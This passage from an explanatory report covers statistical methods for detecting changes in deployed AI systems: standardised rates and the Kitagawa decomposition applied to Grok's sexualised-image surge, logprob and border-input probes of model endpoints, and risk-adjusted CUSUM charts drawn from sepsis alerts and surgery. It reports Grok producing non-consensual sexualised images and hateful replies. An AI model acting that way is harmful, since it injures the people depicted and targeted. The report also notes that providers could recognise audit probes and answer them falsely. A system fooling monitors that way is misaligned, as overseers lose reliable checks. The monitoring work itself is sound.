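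AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of the images up to 1 January but in fewer than 10% by 13–14 January, and took this as a sign of new safeguards. But the limit to paying users had also changed who was asking. Verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and nearly all of them afterwards. If 10% of verified users' images and 61% of everyone else's had shown people in minimal attire, the overall share would have been 50%, and excluding everyone else would have cut it to 10% without any change in Grok's propensity to produce such images. At the other extreme, if users kept making the same requests and Grok complied with the harmless ones as before, its compliance with the rest must have fallen by about 89%. Comparing verified users' images before and after the limit would narrow this range.

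Direct tests give a clearer answer. Conger and colleagues report that after the mid-January restriction, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* describes tests by the news agency Reuters in which Grok still produced sexualised images when users said that the people shown had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all declined the same or nearly the same requests from Reuters.

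### Standardisation

Demographers have long had a similar problem when comparing death rates. A town with many pensioners has a higher death rate than a town of students, even if people of any given age are equally healthy in both. Standardisation removes the difference by applying each town's death rates by age to the same population. For an AI service, the analyst applies the propensities measured in each period to one fixed mix of requests:

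standardised rate = Σ (fixed share of type i) × (current propensity on type i)

Suppose risky requests rise from 1% to 10% of a chatbot's traffic, harmful compliance with them rises from 20% to 30%, and ordinary requests never produce harm. The overall harmful rate then rises from 0.01 × 20% = 0.2% to 0.10 × 30% = 3.0%. The standardised rates are as follows.

| Fixed mix | With the old propensity | With the new propensity |
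|---|---|---|
| 1% risky | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 10% risky | 2.0% | 3.0% |

With either mix, the change in the system makes harm 1.5 times as common, whereas the raw rate rose 15-fold. The choice of mix matters more when propensities move in opposite directions, as in the earlier example where refusals fell on ordinary requests (from 1% to 0.5%) and rose on sensitive ones (from 6% to 8%). The standardised refusal rate falls from 1.5% to 1.25% if 10% of the fixed mix is sensitive, but rises from 3.5% to 4.25% if half of it is. An operator should therefore choose the mix before looking at the results, and also report the separate propensities.

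Standardised rates can be imprecise when the important requests are rare. In a random sample of 10,000 requests from before the change, only 100 would be risky, and the estimate of 20% compliance would have a standard error of 4 points. Scoring 1,000 risky requests instead would reduce the error to 1.3 points. To do this, the operator can oversample risky requests and weight them back to their fixed share.

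### The Kitagawa decomposition

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way of dividing the difference between two rates into a part due to the mix and a part due to the propensities in 1955. With s for the share of each type of request, p for the propensity on it, and 0 and 1 for before and after, the formula is

R₁ − R₀ = Σ (s₁ − s₀) × (p₀ + p₁)/2 + Σ (p₁ − p₀) × (s₀ + s₁)/2

The first sum is the mix part, which weights each change in share by the average propensity. The second is the propensity part, which weights each change in propensity by the average share. Ordinary requests drop out of the example because their propensity is zero, which leaves

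mix: (10% − 1%) × 25% = 2.25 points

propensity: (30% − 20%) × 5.5% = 0.55 points

Together these make up the full rise of 2.8 points. If only the mix had changed, the rate would have risen by 1.8 points, and if only the propensity had changed, by 0.1. The remaining 0.9 points come from the two changes combined, because more people asked and the system also complied more often. Kitagawa's formula splits this equally between mix and propensity. That split is a convention, and it affects almost a third of the rise, so it is better to report all three numbers.

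The formula works on rates, so it leaves out growth in traffic. If the service also grew from one million requests a day to two million, harmful replies would rise from 2,000 to 60,000 a day. That 30-fold increase is the product of twice the traffic, ten times the risky share and 1.5 times the propensity.

### Coarse categories and missing refusals

Both methods assume that requests within a category stay similar over time. Suppose half of the risky requests use blunt wording and the system complies with 10% of them, while the other half use euphemisms and it complies with 30%. Average compliance for the category is 20%. If all users learn to use the euphemisms, it rises to 30%, even though the system treats each wording as before. The entire 0.55 points that the decomposition attributed to propensity would then come from a change in the mix of requests within the category.

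Users copy wording that works. More than half of the Grok requests collected for CIR's *Grok'd* contained similar or repeated phrases, and *Grok'd* predicts that users will adapt once a platform blocks them. The leotards and one-piece suits are a related problem, because a single swimwear category would combine a sharp fall in compliance with bikini requests and little or no fall for other swimwear.

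Replaying a stored set of real requests, as the New York Times did with its 41 questions, keeps the wording fixed. After the July repair, xAI likewise simulated the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's problem responses. But users soon invent phrases that a stored set lacks, so an operator should regularly add recent ones. If the old version of the system still runs, sending the new phrases to both versions separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the change to the system.

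Outsiders may make a different error because they see the published images but not the refusals. If they use the sexualised share of images as a stand-in for propensity, they will underestimate how far propensity has fallen. Suppose that 65 of every 100 images are sexualised and the system then starts refusing half of those requests. Propensity has halved, but the share falls only from 65% to 48% (32.5 out of 67.5). The operator can see the refusals, but they also affect what users do next. Some users rephrase and try again, which adds risky requests to the log, and others give up, which reduces the number of later ones.

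### Demand caused by the shift itself

The decomposition assigns 2.25 of the 2.8 points to the change in mix, but the edited instruction could have caused that change too. Suppose the edit raised compliance from 20% to 30%, people posted the results, and others came to try it. Without the edit, risky requests would have stayed at 1% of traffic and the rate at 0.2%. The edit would then have caused all 2.8 points, including those counted as mix. Because the formula doesn't identify why the mix changed, it can't establish that users caused most of the harm.

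The same problem affects monitoring that adjusts for traffic. In a test that adjusts for the share of risky requests, the expected rate after the change would be 10% × 20% = 2.0%. The observed rate of 3.0% is only 1.0 point above that, whereas the raw rise is 2.8 points. If compliance had risen only from 20% to 22%, the raw rate would have gone from 0.2% to 2.2% and the excess would be 0.2 points, so the adjustment would remove nine-tenths of the rise. It would remove nearly all of the rise if the analyst estimated the link between risky requests and harm partly from data after the change.

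The risk was even greater in July 2025, because Grok's replies became part of the threads it was answering. Some of the hate speech in those threads would have been Grok's own. If an analyst had adjusted for whether a thread contained hate speech, because hostile threads plausibly draw worse replies, the adjustment would have treated an effect of the faulty instructions as an outside cause.

The usual precaution is to adjust only for factors the shift cannot have influenced, such as the hour, the user's country or the user's behaviour before the change. The first hours after a change are also informative, because few users have noticed it yet. xAI's July update went live late in the evening on the US West Coast. Most requests that night would have come from people who did not know about it, so comparing Grok's replies with those from the same hours on earlier nights would have been less affected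 by users trying to provoke it than using the next afternoon's totals.

A canary release does not fully solve the problem when replies are public. Users who see the new version comply will try the same request, including those still on the old version. In the example, risky requests would reach 10% in both groups, with harmful rates of 3.0% on the new version and 2.0% on the old. The comparison correctly shows that the new version complies more often, but it gives an effect on harm of 1.0 percentage point, when releasing the change added 2.8.

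### Total harm and propensity

Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X's first official response to the image surge blamed the users who had made the requests. This is a poor defence even if Grok's propensity did not change that winter. A service that complies with 20% of risky requests has the same fault whether they make up 1% of its traffic or 10%, and the surge only increases the harm. With 1% compliance, the same surge would have left the harmful rate at 0.1%, half the 0.2% in the example before anyone noticed a problem.

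The cause of the rise makes no difference to people whose pictures Grok altered. Total harm is the right measure for deciding whether to switch off a feature, how many moderators to call in and how many victims to notify, because these decisions depend on the number of harmful outputs. It is also the natural place for regulators to start, although they need evidence about the system and the company's precautions too. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, reported in October 2026 that it had gathered its evidence on Grok and would decide whether X had met its legal duties, including its duty to assess the risk of illegal content. The European Commission is also investigating, and an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

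Standardised propensity is the better measure for finding a cause and checking a repair. Total harm can fall because a trend has passed or fewer people have access, as may have happened in part after 9 January, and the fault is then still there when requests next surge. xAI's handling of the July episode followed this division. It switched Grok off because of the volume of abuse, before it had found the cause, and then identified the faulty lines by testing Grok with and without them.

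## Checking 189 model endpoints with one fixed prompt

The New York Times could separate Grok's behaviour from its users' requests because it asked every version the same 41 questions. A fixed probe applies this idea continuously by sending the same prompt each time, so a lasting change in the answers points to a change somewhere in the service.

### One letter in, one token out

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the probe to the single letter "x". They sent it every hour to each endpoint, the address at which a provider offers a particular model to other software, and asked for one token in reply. They analysed the log probabilities, or logprobs, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. Endpoints that provide logprobs return between five and 20 of them, depending on the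 provider.

A meaningless prompt like "x" works because retraining or compressing a model typically changes all its weights, which slightly alters its response to almost any prompt. Of the 16 prompts tested, the longest (33 tokens) did only about one percentage point better than "x".

To compare two periods, the analyst averages each token's logprob within each period and computes

S = (1/m) × Σ |mean logprob of token i before − mean logprob of token i after|

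where m is the number of different tokens seen. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the analyst gives it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value cannot be higher. Here is a made-up example with two tokens and four replies from each period.

| Token | Before | Mean | After | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.51, −0.49, −0.52, −0.48 | −0.50 | −0.61, −0.59, −0.62, −0.58 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
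| "It" | −1.22, −1.18, −1.24, −1.16 | −1.20 | −1.02, −0.98, −1.04, −0.96 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

S is the average of 0.10 and 0.20, or 0.15. A permutation test checks whether S is larger than chance would produce. If nothing changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and the analyst can regroup the eight replies into any two sets of four. There are 70 ways to do this. Only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped give an S as high as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With three replies from each period, there would be only 20 divisions, and the p-value could never fall below 0.10, however large the change. With large samples, the analyst tries a random selection of divisions instead of all of them.

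The test does not require the logprobs to be normally distributed, but correlation between neighbouring hours still causes extra false alarms, as it does for a CUSUM.

Detecting a change takes far fewer replies with logprobs than with text alone. In the example, the probability of "Hello" falls from 61% to 55%. An analyst who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 1,150 replies from each period for an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

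### The controlled experiment

The main earlier method for this problem uses only text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from two sources, such as a provider's endpoint and a trusted copy of the same model. They then count the positions at which pairs of replies have the same token or character, and compute

distance = agreement within the first set + agreement within the second − 2 × agreement between the sets

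If both sets come from the same model, replies should agree about as well across the sets as within them, so the distance should be near zero. With ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77% against changes such as compressing the model or adding a hidden watermark to its text. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than $1.

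Chauvin and colleagues compared logprob tracking with this test and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They made 58 variants of each of five open-weight models (anyone can download the weights). They trained some variants further on between one and 512 examples. For others, they removed some of the weights or added random noise to them. Each trial compared ten replies per prompt from the original model with ten from a variant, or with ten more from the original. For logprob tracking, they mixed the probes with other requests to imitate a busy server.

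| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

AUC is the area under the curve that plots a detector's rate of true alarms against its rate of false alarms. It equals the chance that a random trial with an altered model gives a higher statistic than a random trial with an unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

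The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in their overall accuracy could be chance, but chance can't explain the difference in cost. Logprob tracking was also better at detecting small changes. When the researchers deleted weights, it kept an AUC of 0.9 or more with only one weight in 1,024 gone. The algebra questions reached that level only when one in 16 was gone, and model equality testing only when half were. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute and alters the weights much less.

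The yearly costs assume OpenAI's GPT-4.1 pricing and one reply per prompt per hour, so collecting the ten new replies for a trial would take ten hours. AUC is also a poor guide to performance at the false-alarm rates that matter in practice, because it averages over all rates. An hourly monitor that should raise one false alarm a year needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 8,760.

### The field study

For the field study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months in 2025. They added endpoints at different times, so the average endpoint had under three months of data. The total came to 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly checks. A test at the 5% level would have produced about 19,000 false alarms even if no endpoint had changed.

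They therefore used a much stricter rule. Every hour, they computed S between the latest 24 replies and the 24 before those. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's running mean of S over 100 values.

The rule found 37 changes at 29 endpoints. Two of them were on free endpoints whose paid versions also changed, so there were at most 35 separate events. The average rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or one every 14 months.

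Of the 37 changes, 34 were in open-weight models. Most endpoints served such models, which explains only part of the imbalance. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5, about four times the rate. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, compared with about six expected at the average rate. The provider Hyperbolic also had none, but in only 1.8 endpoint-years, so this could easily be chance.

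No provider confirmed a specific change, so the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One alarm, at the provider Chutes, was probably trivial. The probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, which suggests a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

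The field study also does not show how often small changes happen. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities rose or fell by a factor of 2.7 on average. The rule would have missed the made-up example, whose S was 0.15, and presumably most of the subtle changes that logprob tracking detected in the laboratory.

### The noise that remains

Other users can still influence the results of a fixed probe. Servers process requests in batches, which are larger when the server is busier. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. Because computers round after each step, the order affects the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The logprobs for "x" therefore vary slightly with how busy the server is.

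Hardware and routing add more noise. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking that a provider runs the model it claims to run, lists chip type and software version among the causes. It also lists mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many internal parts. The choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this noise in four open-weight models, each running on a single chip. It was substantial for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. This only partly helps logprob tracking, because logarithms magnify changes in small probabilities. A rise in a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.2% increases S as much as a rise from 30% to 60%.

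Noise differs between endpoints, so each threshold is based on that endpoint's own history. If S at a quiet endpoint has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01, 12 standard deviations above the mean is only 0.17, so the fixed minimum of 1.0 applies. At a noisy endpoint with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, S has to reach 1.7. This prevents frequent false alarms from unstable endpoints, but a provider whose service is always erratic can make larger changes without being detected.

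The 24-hour windows help with two other confounders. Each window covers a full day, so a daily rhythm in server load largely cancels out. A six-hour disturbance fills only a quarter of a window, so it raises S to about a quarter of what a lasting change of the same size would. The windows also delay detection. A lasting change that would eventually raise S to 2.0 takes 12 hours to raise it to 1.0. Weekly rhythms don't cancel out, and the running mean may not include a weekend because 100 hourly values cover only about four days.

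Chauvin and colleagues found no change between June and December 2025 in the version of GPT-4o that Tschisgale and Wulff tested on physics questions during the same period. This does not contradict the daily rhythm that the physics study reported, because comparing whole days would hide such a rhythm. Averaging the stored logprobs by hour of the day would test for it more sensitively than grading physics answers.

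### Endpoints that return only text

Only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned logprobs. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely.

The method relies on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely token, so most prompts give the same first token every time, even after a small change to the model. When two tokens are tied for most likely, rounding and batch noise determine which one the model chooses. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, and one token then appears every time. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for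 tied prompts and falls to zero for all others.

To find border inputs, the researchers send many single-token prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 reference replies to each of five border inputs, then collect three more at each later check. They measure the change with the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new shares. If the replies to a prompt go from an even split between two tokens to only one of them, the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

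With only three replies, a prompt that is still evenly split gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, which looks just like a change. But all five prompts would do this together only about once in 1,000 checks, because (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024.

In tests on variants of nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative, model equality testing at temperature 0, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The researchers found border inputs on 73–78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. Each model needs its own prompts, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another. After a model changes, an analyst may have to search for border inputs again.

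They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes in which the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. This time there was some confirmation from Together AI's public changelog, which showed that on 29 January 2026 the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the logprob study, but the endpoints and alarm rules differed. At these endpoints' prices, hourly checks would cost $0.52 a year on average.

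### What a one-token probe misses

Both methods test for any difference, and many differences don't matter to users. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with the gap in accuracy on a programming test and found that one explained only 39% of the variation in the other. In some cases two versions gave very different answers, but nearly all were wrong, so their accuracy was similar. An alarm therefore doesn't show whether a change is harmful. Detecting harm requires a test that tracks errors or unsafe answers. An alarm doesn't identify the cause either, since a new chip and a new model can both change the logprobs.

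Some serious faults would not change the first token after "x". For example, a provider could shorten long answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. An endpoint probe also cannot detect faults in a product built on top of the model, such as those in Claude Code in 2026. Chauvin and colleagues cite the 2025 change to Grok's instructions as a reason for monitoring, but those instructions governed Grok's replies on X, so a probe of xAI's developer endpoints would presumably have missed the change.

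Faults that affect only certain users or requests are also hard to catch. In August 2025, 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. A set of 24 hourly probes would have had about an 18% chance of including at least one misrouted request, and averaging the results would have diluted its effect. Sticky routing would have made the results depend mostly on which servers the analyst's account reached.

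A provider can also recognise the probe, since few customers send "x" every hour and ask for one token. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could detect specially constructed queries and send them to the genuine model. Such a provider could also store the old logprobs and return them. This matters mainly to an analyst who suspects cheating, rather than one looking for accidents at an honest provider. A provider's ordinary rules can also make each probe more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

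### Varied probes and their cost

A larger set of questions covers more of a model's behaviour and is harder to fool with a simple trick. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) send 800 short requests per measurement, using a fixed set of prompts that works for any model. They convert the replies into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, then compare these with the baseline using a permutation test. Their system combines evidence from successive measurements with an anytime-valid method and starts a new baseline after each alarm.

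In controlled tests, the system needed only the next hourly measurement to detect a new model family, a new version, different serving software or compression. It needed 18 measurements to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In real use, the provider Parasail confirmed that one alarm coincided with a switch of hardware supplier after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every measurement in November 2025 raised an alarm. A monitor that resets its baseline after each alarm cannot distinguish a new change there from the usual instability.

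An analyst who only wants to know which model is answering needs fewer requests. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five questions 50 times each, such as which number or colour the model would pick from a list, because models have characteristic preferences. They tested this on 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models whose results they analysed by sample size, the 250 requests gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over cases where the endpoint served the genuine model and cases where it served one of 15 substitutes. Comparing the answers with stored results for other models can also identify the substitute, which helps to find the cause. But the substitutes were all different models, so the results don't show whether the questions would detect a slightly retrained version of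 the same model.

Each such audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048. Running it every hour would cost between $26 and $420 a year, compared with $0.14 for logprob tracking. Running it once a day would cost between $1 and $18 a year.

The choice of probes also depends on which changes the analyst wants to ignore. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) records which of several equivalent tools a model picks for a task, such as one of three calendar programs, over 1,000 requests. When a provider added its own instructions to an unchanged model, this test wrongly reported a different model 7% of the time, compared with 67% for model equality testing. The lower error rate is useful for checking whether a provider has swapped the model. Someone monitoring behaviour would instead want a test that detects added instructions, because they can change the answers users get, as they did with Grok.

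None of these question sets tests long sessions, which cost much more to imitate. At the GPT-4.1 price used in the logprob study, processing a single 50,000-token conversation as input costs $0.15, slightly more than sending "x" every hour for a year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore propose logprob tracking as a first check, followed by a fuller investigation if it raises an alarm. An operator who ran longer tests only after an alarm would miss faults that logprob tracking cannot detect, so some longer tests also have to run on a schedule.

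## Hospital sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

A system can stop working well even if its answers to fixed probes don't change. This may have happened in spring 2020 to the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model, made by the electronic health records company Epic Systems, scored each patient's record from 0 to 100 at regular intervals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression with static coefficients, so the same record would have got the same score before and during the pandemic.

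*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, at most once per patient per day. It lined up the hospitals' data by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
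| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 43% more sepsis alerts than three weeks before it, even though they had 35% fewer patients. The change was easy to detect because the share of patients with alerts had stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% in the nine weeks up to and including the first case, then reached 10.6% one week later.

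Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that switched the model off. But Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we cannot tell from their counts whether the extra alerts were false. They note that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many alerts may have been for patients in real danger.

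### Three explanations for the extra alerts

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left a sicker group of patients. This fits the first week after the first case, when the share of patients with alerts rose although the number of alerts fell slightly. The cancellations cannot explain the later weeks. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced only the old total of 953 alerts a day, a rate of 14%. The actual total was 1,363, so at least 410 alerts a day came from an increase in seriously ill patients or from something new in the records.

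COVID-19 patients were also a new group. Epic had released the model in 2018, so its developers could not have had records of them. A regression still produces a score for an unfamiliar record, because it only multiplies the recorded values by its coefficients and adds the results.

The third possibility is the one that Finlayson and colleagues describe, that a fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as often as before. To separate it from the others, let x stand for the recorded inputs and y for whether the patient has sepsis:

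P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, while P(y | x), the risk of sepsis for a given set of inputs, stays the same. It happens, for example, when a hospital has more seriously ill patients of familiar kinds. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), such as a change in what a fever indicates. Patients of a new kind change P(x), but nobody yet knows their P(y | x), so the model's scores for them are guesses.

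The model's response to a given record stays the same in both cases, so neither is a behaviour shift. Similarly, if a chatbot gives the correct fee for a visa and the government then raises the fee, the same answer becomes wrong.

A fixed model's score depends only on its inputs x, so the number of alerts changes only if the number of patients or their inputs change. The rise in alerts per patient therefore shows that the inputs changed, but it isn't evidence for or against concept shift, which would not have changed the count on its own. Detecting concept shift requires a record of which patients actually had sepsis. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore propose separate tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.

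The same event can be a concept shift or a covariate shift, depending on which data the model uses. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 patients with a fever used to have bacterial sepsis. Another 1,000 then arrive with a fever and COVID-19, and 50 of them have bacterial sepsis. The risk among patients with a fever falls from 20% to 12.5%, which is a concept shift for a model that uses only fever. For a model that also uses a COVID-19 test result, it is a covariate shift, because more patients have the virus but the risk for a given test result is unchanged, at 20% without the virus and 5% with it.

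Even with outcome data, someone has to decide what counts as sepsis. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. An alert for a COVID-19 patient with failing organs might be correct under a broad definition of sepsis but of little use to a nurse instructed to start antibiotics.

### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

Once outcomes are available, a chart can allow for how ill the patients were. Surgeons needed such a chart because those who take the hardest cases lose more patients. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted the CUSUM for this purpose. A risk model, fitted to the baseline period, predicts each patient's probability of death, p_t, before the operation. After it, the analyst computes

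S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t)

W_t = ln[R / (1 − p_t + R·p_t)] if patient t dies

W_t = ln[1 / (1 − p_t + R·p_t)] if patient t survives

and raises an alarm when S_t reaches a limit. R is the change in the odds of death that the analyst wants to detect, where the odds are p/(1 − p). Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, call R = 2, a doubling of the odds, a common choice. W_t is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the patient's outcome is with changed odds than with unchanged ones. For two patients and a doubling of the odds, the calculation goes as follows.

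| | Predicted risk 2% | Predicted risk 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of death | 0.020 | 0.667 |
| Doubled odds | 0.041 | 1.333 |
| Risk with doubled odds | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Score if the patient dies | ln(2/1.02) = +0.673 | ln(2/1.40) = +0.357 |
| Score if the patient survives | ln(1/1.02) = −0.020 | ln(1/1.40) = −0.336 |

A death at 2% risk adds almost twice as much to the sum as a death at 40% risk. It takes 34 survivals at 2% risk to cancel one death at that risk, but at 40% risk a single survival almost cancels a death. High-risk patients are still more informative, because low-risk patients so rarely die. If the odds of death have doubled, a patient at 40% risk raises the sum by 0.060 on average, and a patient at 2% risk raises it by only 0.007.

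Steiner and colleagues tested the risk-adjusted chart on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre from 1992 to 1998. Their risk model estimated the chance of death at 2.5% for the lowest-risk patients and 86% for the highest-risk. Among trainee surgeons' patients, 2.5% died, compared with 6.6% overall. An unadjusted chart signalled in early 1995 that trainees were doing better than their colleagues. It also signalled a rise in deaths for one experienced surgeon. Both signals disappeared after risk adjustment, because trainees got the simple cases and experienced surgeons got the hard ones. The adjusted chart gives a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients and takes an average of 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death. A chart that adds up actual minus predicted deaths takes 485 at the same false-alarm rate.

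For a chatbot, p_t becomes the predicted probability of failure on a request, estimated from features such as topic, language and length. Suppose the chatbot fails on 2% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, and a tenth of requests are hard. Its overall failure rate is then 5.8%. If the share of hard requests doubles, the rate rises to 9.6%. If a fault instead doubles the odds of failure on every request, the rate rises to 9.2%. These overall rates are nearly the same, but the risk-adjusted CUSUM separates the two cases. With the new mix, the average score per request is −0.017, so the sum keeps returning to zero. With the fault, the average is +0.013, and the sum typically passes a limit of 4.5 within a few hundred requests.

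Two details from surgery are relevant to monitoring AI systems. The risk score that Steiner and colleagues used leaves out some real risk factors, such as how difficult the arteries are to operate on, because a surgeon who exaggerated them would always seem to do better than predicted. Similarly, an operator should not let the monitored model rate the difficulty of its own requests, since an update might make it rate more of them as hard. When a trainee's operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the case counted as the senior's. If a chatbot passes difficult conversations to human staff, the operator should instead count them as the chatbot's.

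### When the predicted risks are wrong

The adjustment is only as good as the predictions, which go out of date. Suppose an operator fits a difficulty model in January, when the chatbot fails on 40% of hard requests, and improvements lower that to 25% by June, halving the odds of failure. If a fault in July doubles the odds, the failure rate returns to the 40% that the model predicts, and the chart raises no alarm. Steiner and colleagues therefore run a second chart to detect falling odds. In this example, it would have raised an alarm in the spring, prompting the operator to estimate the risks again.

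Sepsis models also become less accurate over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compares a model's results on patients from 2008–2010, the period of its training data, with those on patients from 2017–2019. In the later period, out of every 100 intensive-care patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and gave seven more false alarms among the other 89.

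A change in how staff record diagnoses can make predictions wrong within a day. In the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of new US sepsis codes and payment categories. When these took effect, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, while the recorded death rate of septic patients fell. This was probably because hospitals began applying the label to milder cases.

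This can hide a real decline in care. Suppose 100 patients with a sepsis code each have a 30% risk of death, and a new rule gives the code to 100 milder patients who each have a 5% risk. A risk model that still assigns 30% to everyone with the code predicts 60 deaths, when 35 is normal. If care then deteriorates and the odds of death double for every patient, about 56 die, which is still fewer than predicted, so the average score is negative and the chart tends to stay near zero. Similarly, if an updated topic classifier labels easy questions as medical, a chatbot's difficulty model could rate them as too hard and hide a real decline in its answers.

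A risk model adjusts least well for a shock unlike anything in its data. According to the supplement, Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, relied too much on the usual flu seasons and completely missed the H1N1 pandemic. If a risk model fitted before 2020 gave COVID-19 patients a 5% risk of death when the true risk was 20%, the extra deaths would look like a decline in care on a risk-adjusted chart.

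One precaution is not to score such patients. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built a sepsis model that labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of scoring them. An analyst could leave these patients out of the risk-adjusted chart and plot their number separately, which would show a sudden influx of unfamiliar cases. But as with excluding a known shock, the risk-adjusted chart would not show any fault that affects only the excluded patients.

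### When an alert changes the outcome

Sepsis alerts are hard to evaluate because they prompt treatment that changes the outcomes they predict. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of septic shock without prompt treatment, and that such treatment halves the risk. If doctors treat 30 of them because of the alerts, 34 patients go into shock, but if doctors come to trust the model and treat 90, only 22 do. The model then appears to overestimate the risk by more than before, although its predictions of what would happen without treatment are still correct. A change-point test on its accuracy would show a decline starting when doctors began to act on more of the alerts.

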